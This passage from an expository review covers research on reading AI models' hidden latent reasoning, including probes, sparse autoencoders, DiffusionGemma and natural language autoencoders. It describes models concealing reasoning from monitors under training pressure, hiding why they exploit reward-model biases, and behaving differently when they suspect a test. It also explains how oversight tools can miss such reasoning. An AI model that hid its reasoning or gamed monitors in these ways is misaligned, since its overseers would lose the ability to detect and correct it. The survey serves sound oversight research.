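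Rodrigues and Kang also tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Deleting the 50 most active features on Sudoku reduced accuracy by 3.6 points, and deleting 50 random ones reduced it by 3.4. They acknowledge that a feature's activity may be a poor guide to its importance. They had more success finding where the solution was. Swapping the fast state between two mazes ruined around half of the valid paths, so that state evidently contained the route. But they couldn't break the plan into parts that a person could read.

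### DiffusionGemma

The best evidence from a model that people actually use comes from Google DeepMind's study of DiffusionGemma. Anyone can read the model's draft tokens after each revision. What they can't read directly is a second set of numbers that the model passes along with the draft, one vector for each position. Each of these vectors is a weighted average of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The weights are the probabilities that the model currently gives to each token:

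    hidden vector = sum over tokens of (probability × embedding)

A vector like this could hold several alternatives at once, or small signals spread over thousands of unlikely tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tested whether the model needed those signals. At every revision, the researchers used a version of the logit lens to keep only the tokens with a probability above 3%, and replaced the rest with uninformative filler. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks.

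This is a stronger test than showing that a tool can find something in a vector. The researchers forced the information through a list of words and the model still worked, so whatever they removed wasn't needed for those tasks. None of the other studies comes as close to showing coverage. The vectors could still have held other information, since what is unnecessary for a maths benchmark can matter elsewhere.

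The surviving tokens also had to make sense. On 800 real user prompts, more than 85% of these tokens were the final word at that position, a nearby word in the final text, or something similar to either. Most of the hidden information was therefore just guesses about what the model was going to write.

The researchers then compared DiffusionGemma with the ordinary Gemma 4 model on tests in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning and output and tries to infer what influenced them. The two models scored about the same. This result is less informative than it sounds, because long answers take many blocks, and each new block can build on the finished text of earlier ones. DiffusionGemma also never misbehaved on the one dataset designed to tempt the models into it, so the tests couldn't show whether a monitor would have caught misbehavior.

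Individual drafts also didn't always show how the model had reached its answer. In one case, the researchers asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers and only then replaced it with "Gold". This step is visible in the drafts but not in the finished text. In another case, the model held two versions of a sentence at once, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. A person looking at the leading tokens would have had to work out which ones belonged to the same version.

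The researchers conclude that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warn that future latent models may not. The weighted average pulls the hidden vectors towards real words, which helps the logit lens considerably. Coconut, by contrast, feeds back its raw hidden state. They also expect that a different architecture, or a lot of training that rewards only correct outcomes, could make the hidden states much harder to read.

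### Without written steps to imitate

Like Coconut, CODI learns from written solutions, by training to match a version of itself that writes out its reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that their encouraging results may be a product of this training. If a model has learned to replace "10 × 3 = 30" with a vector, it isn't surprising to find 30 in the vector.

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (September 2026), Cheng and Zhang removed the written steps altogether. They trained a four-layer model with six continuous thoughts from scratch on 400,000 puzzles, without showing it any worked solutions. Each puzzle lists facts of the form "A is B" and asks which of two candidates follows from a given starting point. The training puzzles needed chains of three to six facts, and the test puzzles needed seven to twelve. The model did better on these longer chains than versions that answered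 directly or wrote out their reasoning.

To find out how, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of puzzles that differed only in a swap at one point in the chain, which reversed the correct answer. They then copied a thought from one run into the other. If the swap was near the start of the chain, copying an early thought changed the answer. If it was further along, only copying a later thought did. This is what we would expect if the model starts with one item and adds the items it can reach from there, going a little further with each thought.

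The researchers next removed parts of the model one at a time to see which ones this process needed. Eight of the twenty parts they examined were enough for the model to make the same choice as the full one on 90.9% of new puzzles, compared with 55.8% for eight random parts. One attention head picks out facts that start from something already reached and retrieves what they lead to. A feed-forward network then helps add the result to the next thought.

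Hidden reasoning can therefore be understood even when nobody supplied written steps. Cheng and Zhang's explanation is in some ways deeper than a list of numbers from the logit lens, because it covers how the model gets from one thought to the next. But they needed much more help to produce it. They knew which algorithms could solve the puzzles, so they could compare the thoughts with each one, and they could generate as many matched pairs as they liked. This help mattered because a pattern that looks like search doesn't by itself show that a model is searching. Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in comparison models without the recurrence.

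The clearest results also came from a model that Cheng and Zhang had modified to make it easier to study. When it answered, it had access only to its thoughts, not to the original question. The step-by-step pattern was less clear in the version that, like Coconut, still had access to the question.

Researchers can't look up the right algorithm for a frontier model in the same way, because nobody knows in advance how it will plan a software project or whether it will decide to deceive someone. Arithmetic is also unusually convenient because a small number is often a single token and anyone can work out which numbers should appear. The logit lens misses directions that don't line up with any word and ideas that take several tokens to express, which could easily include "this looks like a safety test."

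None of these studies shows what happens when a developer trains a large model's continuous thoughts heavily on success at difficult tasks. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but their method adjusted the model only through its written tokens. The earlier training on written solutions still influenced the latent steps most.

### Longer chains

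The arithmetic problems in these studies take only a few steps, while leading models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning for a single task. Small error rates add up quickly over that distance. If a tool reads each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it reads all n steps correctly with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps correct | All 100 steps correct |
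|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A tool that is right 95% of the time sounds good, but it would almost never read a 100-step chain without a mistake.

Each extra step in a solution seems to make the others harder to find. When the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search found 99% of two-step solutions but only 38% of five-step ones. If each step had kept the same, independent chance of being found, the search would have found about 97% of the five-step solutions. For the CODI version, the search's success rate fell from 85% to 20%, where the same calculation predicts about 67%.

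Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models, which may not be able to hold a longer solution in six thoughts. If so, a model with more thoughts might stay readable on longer problems. They also describe another study of CODI that found something similar on a different task. The model's thoughts held the intermediate results of very short chains, but the middle results were missing for longer chains. A model can evidently reach the right answer without taking every step a person would expect, and in that case a better lens won't find the missing steps.

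A monitor can catch a harmful plan without reading every step. If the plan involves five incriminating steps and the tool has a 50% chance of reading each one, it will read at least one about 97% of the time. But this again assumes that the errors are independent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results on wrong answers are a reason to doubt that, because their method failed most often when the model had departed from a correct solution. A tool that works best when the model reasons as expected could miss all five steps.

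## How can anyone tell that a reading is right?

When a model does school arithmetic, researchers can check a reading of its reasoning against the correct solution, but they have no known answer to check against when they monitor for deception. If a tool's output describes a model as double-checking its work when it is looking for a way to cheat, the mistake will sound plausible, and nobody will have a written version of the reasoning to compare it with.

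Some tests of a reading show little more than that it sounds sensible. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a model that reasons in latent thoughts and then decodes them into text. GPT-4o scored how well the decoded text agreed with the model's final answer, from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.5 when the answer was right and 0.26 when it was wrong, which the paper takes as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning. But a decoder that ignored the model's reasoning and just wrote a correct solution to each problem would also produce text that agreed with the right answers and clashed with the wrong ones.

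When a tool uses a language model to describe activations in words, part of the description can come from that language model's own knowledge instead of the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that such a tool may need training on the same data as the model it inspects, as we would expect if this were happening.

### Information that is there but not used

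Interpretability researchers met an early version of this problem with probes. A probe learns from labelled examples, so a powerful one can learn the task by itself and use the hidden state only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probes to predict tags they had randomly assigned to each word in the vocabulary. ELMo had never seen these tags, so a probe could only get them right by memorising which tag went with each word.

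| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network probe would have scored nearly as well on meaningless tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too artificial, because each word always gets the same tag, whereas real words can be ambiguous. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes.

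High selectivity suggests that an outside tool can easily decode the information from the hidden state. The model may still never use that information, as seemed true of the Sudoku probes in the previous section. Only an intervention on the model can test whether it does.

### The same patterns without the recurrence

Researchers have credited continuous thoughts with two kinds of reasoning. On logic puzzles that require following a chain of facts, Coconut seems to track several items at once and then narrow them down, as a search would. On arithmetic, CODI seems to store intermediate results in its thoughts. In June 2026, Aswal and colleagues tested whether the same patterns appear in models that lack the mechanism supposed to produce them.

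The researchers trained several versions of GPT-2 Small. One control kept Coconut's curriculum, in which thoughts gradually replace written steps, but replaced the recurrence with learned placeholder tokens where Coconut feeds its last hidden state back in. Another kept the recurrence but disturbed the curriculum by drawing on a different stage 30% of the time. They also forced thought positions into an ordinary GPT-2 and into one trained only to write out its reasoning.

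The test for search was to stop each model after a given number of thoughts and measure the probability it gave to the items it could have reached by then. Coconut shifted its probability towards the items that led to the goal, as the search account predicts, but so did the control without recurrence. In the control with the disturbed curriculum, the pattern reversed even though the recurrence was intact.

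The evidence for reading CODI's thoughts as a scratchpad was no stronger. Under the logit lens, correct intermediate results appeared more often overall in the control without recurrence than in CODI. CODI's thoughts tended to alternate between results and other tokens, but so did those of several other models, including the one trained only on written reasoning. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of steps in the written solution far less after the early steps, which is hard to reconcile with an orderly scratchpad. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, CODI's alternation disappeared.

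The ordinary GPT-2 showed almost none of these patterns, so the lens alone wasn't creating them. Something in the training produces them, evidently even without recurrence. The amount of attention a model gives to its thoughts was an even worse guide. The ordinary GPT-2 attended heavily to the thought positions forced on it, while Coconut attended little to its own on the logic puzzles.

### How much the answer depends on the thoughts

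Aswal and colleagues next removed the thoughts when running the models. The table gives accuracy for the GPT-2 versions:

| Model | Logic puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Coconut format, no recurrence | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

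Coconut does just as well on the logic puzzles without its latent thoughts, so the search pattern can't explain its score there. On arithmetic, both Coconut and CODI score much lower without them.

The model with the disturbed curriculum got better at arithmetic without its thoughts, scoring 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of the model that always writes out its reasoning. One possible reason is that its training kept mixing in problems with fully written solutions, so it went back to writing out its reasoning when the thoughts were gone. If so, removing the thoughts switched the model to a different method. A removal test can also miss thoughts that matter, because a model may have two ways of reaching the same answer and can use one when researchers disable the other.

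To measure influence more finely, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It compares three runs:

1. The clean run, on the original problem.
2. The corrupted run, on another problem with a different answer.
3. The patched run, on the other problem again, but with one or more hidden states copied in from the clean run.

For each run, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens while writing its answer. They then measured how far the corrupted and patched runs were from the clean one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The indirect effect (IE) of the copied states is

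    IE = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

If the corrupted run has a divergence of 4 and the patched run a divergence of 1, the effect is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so the copied states have restored three quarters of the original behaviour by this measure. A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative value means the patch increased the divergence.

On the logic puzzles, restoring the thoughts recovered nothing, while restoring the hidden states of the question recovered a lot. On arithmetic, restoring a single thought recovered a little. Restoring all six thoughts worked better than anything else for Coconut and CODI, even though the rest of the model was still processing the wrong problem.

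Because of results like these, Aswal and colleagues describe the influence of thoughts as graded, whereas earlier work had asked only whether a model uses its thoughts or bypasses them. They also looked for the directions within each thought that most affected the model's performance. Deleting those directions left accuracy on the logic puzzles unchanged, but amplifying them changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. So even thoughts that the model can do without can affect its answer. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers multiplied the directions by up to 100, which can push a model into states it would never reach in normal use, and because on arithmetic, amplifying random directions changed the answers about as often.

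The Llama results are messier. Removing the placeholders from the model without recurrence cut its arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%, a bigger drop than Coconut's, from 33.2% to 12.1%. Extra positions evidently help a model even when no hidden state passes from one to the next. Restoring Coconut's thoughts also had little effect, even though removing them had a large one. Nor did Llama show the relationship found in GPT-2, where the more influential thoughts had changed more from step to step. That relationship might have helped a monitor find the thoughts worth reading.

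### Steps that don't follow one another

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found that latent thoughts often don't each build on the one before, though a list of decoded results can look like such a sequence. They studied Coconut and CODI versions of three models, the largest with about four billion parameters. They changed one thought and measured how this affected the model's preferred answer at each later thought.

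In models that reasoned in writing, most of the influence passed from one step to the next. In the latent models, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early thought to the last one. If the lens shows 30, then 40, then 70, we can't assume that the 70 depended on the vector that held the 40. We need to establish how the results influenced each other as well as the order in which they appeared.

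Li and colleagues also replaced single thoughts with zeros and counted how often the final answer changed. On arithmetic, the rate reached 10% to 20% or more for several models, and some thoughts mattered much more than others. On common-sense questions, it mostly stayed below 10%. Zeros can disrupt a model regardless of which thought they replace, so the differences between thoughts are more informative than the rates.

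Their most awkward result for anyone building a monitor concerns yes-or-no questions. They chose questions that a model answered both ways when they sampled it repeatedly, and measured at each thought how much support the less likely answer still had:

    score = min(probability of yes, probability of no)

A score near zero means that the model has settled on an answer. Li and colleagues calculated this score in two ways. Scoring both answers in a fixed answer template gave low values from the first thought onwards, as if the model had decided almost at once. Inserting the thought into a separate prompt and reading the next-token probabilities gave much higher values, which fell only at the last thought. Both readouts may be accurate if the first measures what the model is inclined to output and the second measures what its hidden state still contains. A monitor with only one readout would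 have reached a confident conclusion about when the model settled on an answer, but that conclusion would have depended on which readout it used.

### Readings from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. It found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that AI interpretability has the same weakness. (Maxime Peyrard is an author of both this paper and the one by Aswal and colleagues, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.)

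Their own example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs of whether each review was positive. Many individual measurements correlated with the answer, and a probe did better than guessing, even though the network had not learned anything about films. Random weights scramble a sentence but preserve differences between words, so "terrible" still produces a different vector from "wonderful", which is enough for a probe to learn from.

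Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations. For the probe, the remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained network does better. Twenty copies can be enough for a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value with B copies is 1/(B + 1). Méloux and colleagues call beating randomised copies a low bar, and for latent reasoning it clearly is, because a control that has learned the same task, like the one without recurrence, is much harder to beat than a network that has learned nothing.

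The usual measures of sparse autoencoders often fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on ordinary and randomised versions of the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A second language model described each feature in words, and they tested whether those descriptions helped to identify the text on which the feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions did about as well for random networks as for trained ones. However, many features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how abstract features are, as well as how easy they are to describe.

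*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. One version fixed the direction of every feature at random, so the autoencoder couldn't learn which directions to use. Autoencoders of this kind scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well a language model could interpret their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

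On a test of whether editing a feature changes the model's behaviour in the intended way, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. So a successful intervention doesn't guarantee that a reading is correct either, unless it works better than a similar intervention based on a meaningless reading.

### How far this conflicts with the optimistic results

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's findings agree with much of this evidence, although their high recovery rates seem hard to reconcile with it. Like Aswal and colleagues, they found that the thoughts hardly matter on logic puzzles but do matter on arithmetic. Their search through unrelated solutions also showed that the lens doesn't find a solution in just any list of numbers, but it couldn't show whether a model without recurrence would have produced the same numbers.

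Intermediate results found in such a control can still be meaningful, because the control runs a full stack of layers at every placeholder and may well calculate 30 and 40 there. Finding them undermines the claim that recurrence is responsible, but a monitor doesn't need that claim to be true as long as the model uses the numbers.

The greater problem for a monitor is that the amount it can read is a poor guide to how much the model depends on what it reads. Among the GPT-2 models, the control without recurrence had more readable results than CODI, but lost only 5 points on arithmetic without its thoughts, compared with CODI's 16. In Llama, the version with the disturbed curriculum had almost nothing readable in its thoughts, yet still lost about 2 points without them, though that drop is small enough to leave some doubt.

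The main disagreement is over Dilgren and Wiegreffe's broader conclusion that current latent models largely encode interpretable processes. Their method of changing a number in the question tests whether the thought depends on the question. It doesn't test whether the answer depends on the thought, and they don't claim to have shown that. The earlier patching study of CODI did find evidence of this dependence, so their conclusion holds up fairly well for short arithmetic in that model. Extending it to other models and tasks would require repeating the patching test for each.

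Newer work has started to include such tests. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model with a decoder that turns its thoughts into complete written steps. On about half of the questions, the decoded text contained every expected intermediate result in the right order. The researchers then used pairs of problems that differed in an intermediate value. The decoded text usually showed the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in earlier designs. Such a test is most convincing when only the thoughts change, because changing the question could affect the reading and the answer separately.

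### Planting something to find

A stronger check is to train a model with a known secret and see whether a tool can uncover it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 small models. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. In one example, the model says yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

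An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and tried to work out the rule behind them. A second agent used that guess to predict 90 more decisions. When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they didn't, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each input improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps inside a model, gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected what information the model had received rather than which parts determined the decision.

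Zhong and colleagues designed the experiment this way because a tool can look useful when it only repeats what anyone could have learned by other means. They also prove a limit on how much it can help:

    gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond what the examples and the model's own explanation provide. The same comparison would be useful for latent reasoning. A capable language model can often guess from the question and answer alone how another model solved a problem, so a reading of the thoughts should have to beat that guess.

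These models make a single decision and don't reason through a long chain of thoughts, so the result provides little direct evidence about Coconut or CODI. But the rules are simple and the researchers know them exactly, which should make the task easier than auditing a frontier model.

The person or model doing the reading should also not know the secret. Someone who knows that a model favours Italian food will notice "pasta" in a list of decoded words and may overlook the other forty. In the best-known blind audit, several teams used tools including sparse autoencoders to identify a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful with such successes in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian dishes or bringing up submarines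 in military conversations, and used seven training methods for each quirk. Models trained for the same quirk showed it about equally often.

How easily the tools uncovered a planted quirk varied a great deal with the training method. Mixing the quirk into a model's normal later training, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise, often made it harder to find than adding it at the end. Quirks were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another quirky model's outputs. A fair test for latent reasoning would therefore plant the same hidden reasoning in several ways and report the worst result along with the average.

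### Measuring what a reading misses

Planted secrets also let us measure how often a tool misses something. If a tool finds all of 100 planted plans, and the cases are independent, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of plans of that kind. This estimate doesn't extend to other kinds of plans, and a test can only include kinds of reasoning that somebody thought of. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that even familiar kinds can be harder to find when they arise in a different way.

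This is why coverage is harder to establish than content or cause. A single good experiment can be enough to establish content or cause, but it can't show that a reading has missed nothing important.

Measures that seem to capture completeness can be badly misleading. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations by combining features from a known list of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three had found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best had found 43%. The features they found were nearly all common, because learning a rare feature does little to increase the variation an autoencoder accounts for. Real features may be easier to separate than these random ones, but we would expect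 a plan to deceive the developer to be rare.

The DiffusionGemma study took the more promising approach of discarding everything its readers couldn't interpret and checking that the model still worked. This puts a limit on how much the discarded part matters without anyone having to list what is in it. The limit applies only to the tasks tested, so a safety case would need to include tasks on which the model has a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. If a model could still carry out a planted sabotage task with only the readable part of its thoughts, its overseers would at least know that the sabotage had to pass through something they could read.

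### Training against the reader

All of this evidence is reliable only if the model hasn't learned to produce good readings. Suppose a developer uses a tool to flag deceptive thoughts and penalises the model whenever the tool flags one. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer planning to deceive, or by representing the plan in a way that the tool doesn't detect. The flags disappear in both cases, so the developer can't use the tool to determine which one happened.

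Skaf and others, cited by Li and colleagues, found that models under pressure to keep certain things out of their written reasoning could learn to conceal the reasoning while still carrying it out. Hidden states may give models more room to do this, because reasoning there doesn't have to look like ordinary language.

Rewarding a model for readable thoughts is less obviously dangerous than penalising bad ones, and it might produce models that are easier to understand. But it undermines the evidence in the same way, because the training pushes the readability score up whether or not the readings are true. The same happens more slowly if a developer trains several models and keeps the one that looks cleanest.

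A developer can keep the evidence reliable by setting aside some tools and planted tests and never using them to train models or choose between them. The tools set aside need to work differently from the ones used in training. For example, two versions of the logit lens both depend on the model's output matrix, so if training made some of the model's reasoning unreadable with one, it would probably be unreadable with the other too.

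## Can a model be trained to put hidden states into words?

The logit lens only returns single tokens, but a language model can write whole sentences. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way to train a language model to describe another model's activations. Their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the most direct candidate for reading hidden reasoning at scale. NLAs have revealed information that Claude models left out of their written reasoning, but their descriptions also contain made-up details. No one appears to have published an NLA for a model that reasons in continuous thoughts.

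### From a vector to words and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with the model they want to inspect and make two modified copies of it. The verbaliser takes an activation and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

    activation h → verbaliser → text → reconstructor → estimate ĥ

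To get a vector into the verbaliser, the researchers insert it where the embedding of a word would normally go, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never met an activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore reads passages of text and summarises what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
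2. **Joint training.** The verbaliser describes new activations and the reconstructor turns the descriptions back into vectors. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to a close match, while ordinary supervised training improves the reconstructor. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the writing style it learned in the warm start.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

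    score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

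### What the training rewards

This objective rewards a description when the reconstructor can turn it back into the right vector, even if the description is false or makes no sense to a person. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the score rose. The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable, but neither checks it against what the model computed.

The objective doesn't require the text to be complete either. Suppose 95% of the variation between activations comes from the topic and style of the text, and 5% from the quantities the model is computing. An NLA could then score 0.8 without describing any of those quantities.

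*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could still describe the activation wrongly, just as a witness who calls a suspect "the doctor in the grey coat" may help the police find the right man even if he is a dentist.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well the reconstructor in one publicly released NLA detects errors in descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor scored candidate descriptions against the real activation. The NLA's own description scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent versions containing a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, about 1.5 standard errors above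 chance.

This was a small test, with 35 comparisons of the second kind, and it assumed that the NLA's original description was true. But the judge could compare each description with the activation itself, which no human monitor can do. Reading a chain of reasoning depends on telling apart descriptions that differ by one claim, such as "the model got 30" and "the model got 40".

Training an NLA for longer doesn't necessarily make it reveal more reasoning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, which had to answer competition maths problems immediately with just a number, so any working had to happen in its hidden states. A second model judged whether the NLA's description of the last activation before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula". Such mentions became much more common during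 the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, then declined over the next 400, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may drop the method in favour of details that improve reconstruction more. If so, the reconstruction score is a poor measure of how much reasoning an NLA reveals.

### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

NLAs have still produced useful findings. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used them to look for evaluation awareness, which is when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

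Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random positions in each of Claude's responses. A second model then checked whether any of the 50 descriptions showed that Claude thought it was being evaluated. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), at least one did in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never voiced the suspicion there. The same was true for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but for less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude's written text never mentioned a test.

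Nobody can directly check whether Claude believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. They derived a vector from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they told the model it was being tested. Adding this vector to the activations raised the measured rate of the belief, and subtracting it lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one.

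Šekrst and Geld object that the same results would appear if the activation represented artificial phrasing or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. This explanation fits the results from the rewritten prompts well, but it fits those from the added vector less well because of how the researchers made the vector. Even so, the vector could represent the topic of testing without any belief about the current conversation. Either reading is useful to a company that wants to know whether its tests look different from real use. The difference matters more to someone who wants to treat the description as a statement of what the model thinks.

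The NLA also missed some thoughts. On a test that gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared more often in Claude's written reasoning than in the NLA's descriptions. This is partly because the descriptions covered only 50 positions in a response several thousand tokens long. But even when Claude had written down its suspicion, the descriptions of neighbouring activations didn't include it. If a thought is missing from an NLA's descriptions, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

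### From description to behaviour

Because the reconstructor turns text into vectors, researchers can edit a description and test whether the edit changes what the model does. In one experiment, Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed the rhymes in the description to match, and reconstructed a vector from each version. They then added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation. Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with "mouse" instead.

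In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than the couplet, because the edit didn't contain the word the researchers wanted Claude to write. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

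The most convincing audit findings are the ones that other methods confirmed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they later found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. The NLA worked well here for generating hypotheses to check, which is easier than reliably recording a model's reasoning.

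### The auditing game

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model trained to keep a secret. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the model. The audit counted as a success if the agent discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

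According to Anthropic, the auditor, without access to the model's training data, won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but most attempts still failed. If attempts were independent, twenty of them at a 12% success rate would have about a 92% chance of including at least one success. Someone would then have to identify the correct reports, probably two or three of the twenty.

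The conditions also favoured the NLA because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for a new secret wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model with the secret, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. When it mentioned the study, it may have been drawing on its own memory as well as on the activation. This is a problem for reading latent reasoning, which requires finding out what the model was thinking at a particular step, but not for an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned.

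When the auditor could search the model's original training documents, it did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't improve its results. NLAs seem most valuable when nobody knows what to search for or the data contain no obvious clue.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the conversation. For example, an NLA given a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names, quotations and other specifics. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

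They also found that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring positions, and that deleting true claims from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both patterns are too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. Anthropic reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm important findings by other means.

All these checks concern claims about the text the model has read, because anyone can compare those with the text. A monitor of latent reasoning would need claims about the model's own reasoning, which are harder to check. A capable verbaliser might also draw conclusions that the model never reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying difference from probes and sparse autoencoders, which are too simple to do much reasoning of their own.

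Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by having Claude Opus 4.8 reward accurate descriptions and penalise inaccurate ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since an NLA can avoid false claims by saying very little.

Compute also limits how much of a transcript can be described. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

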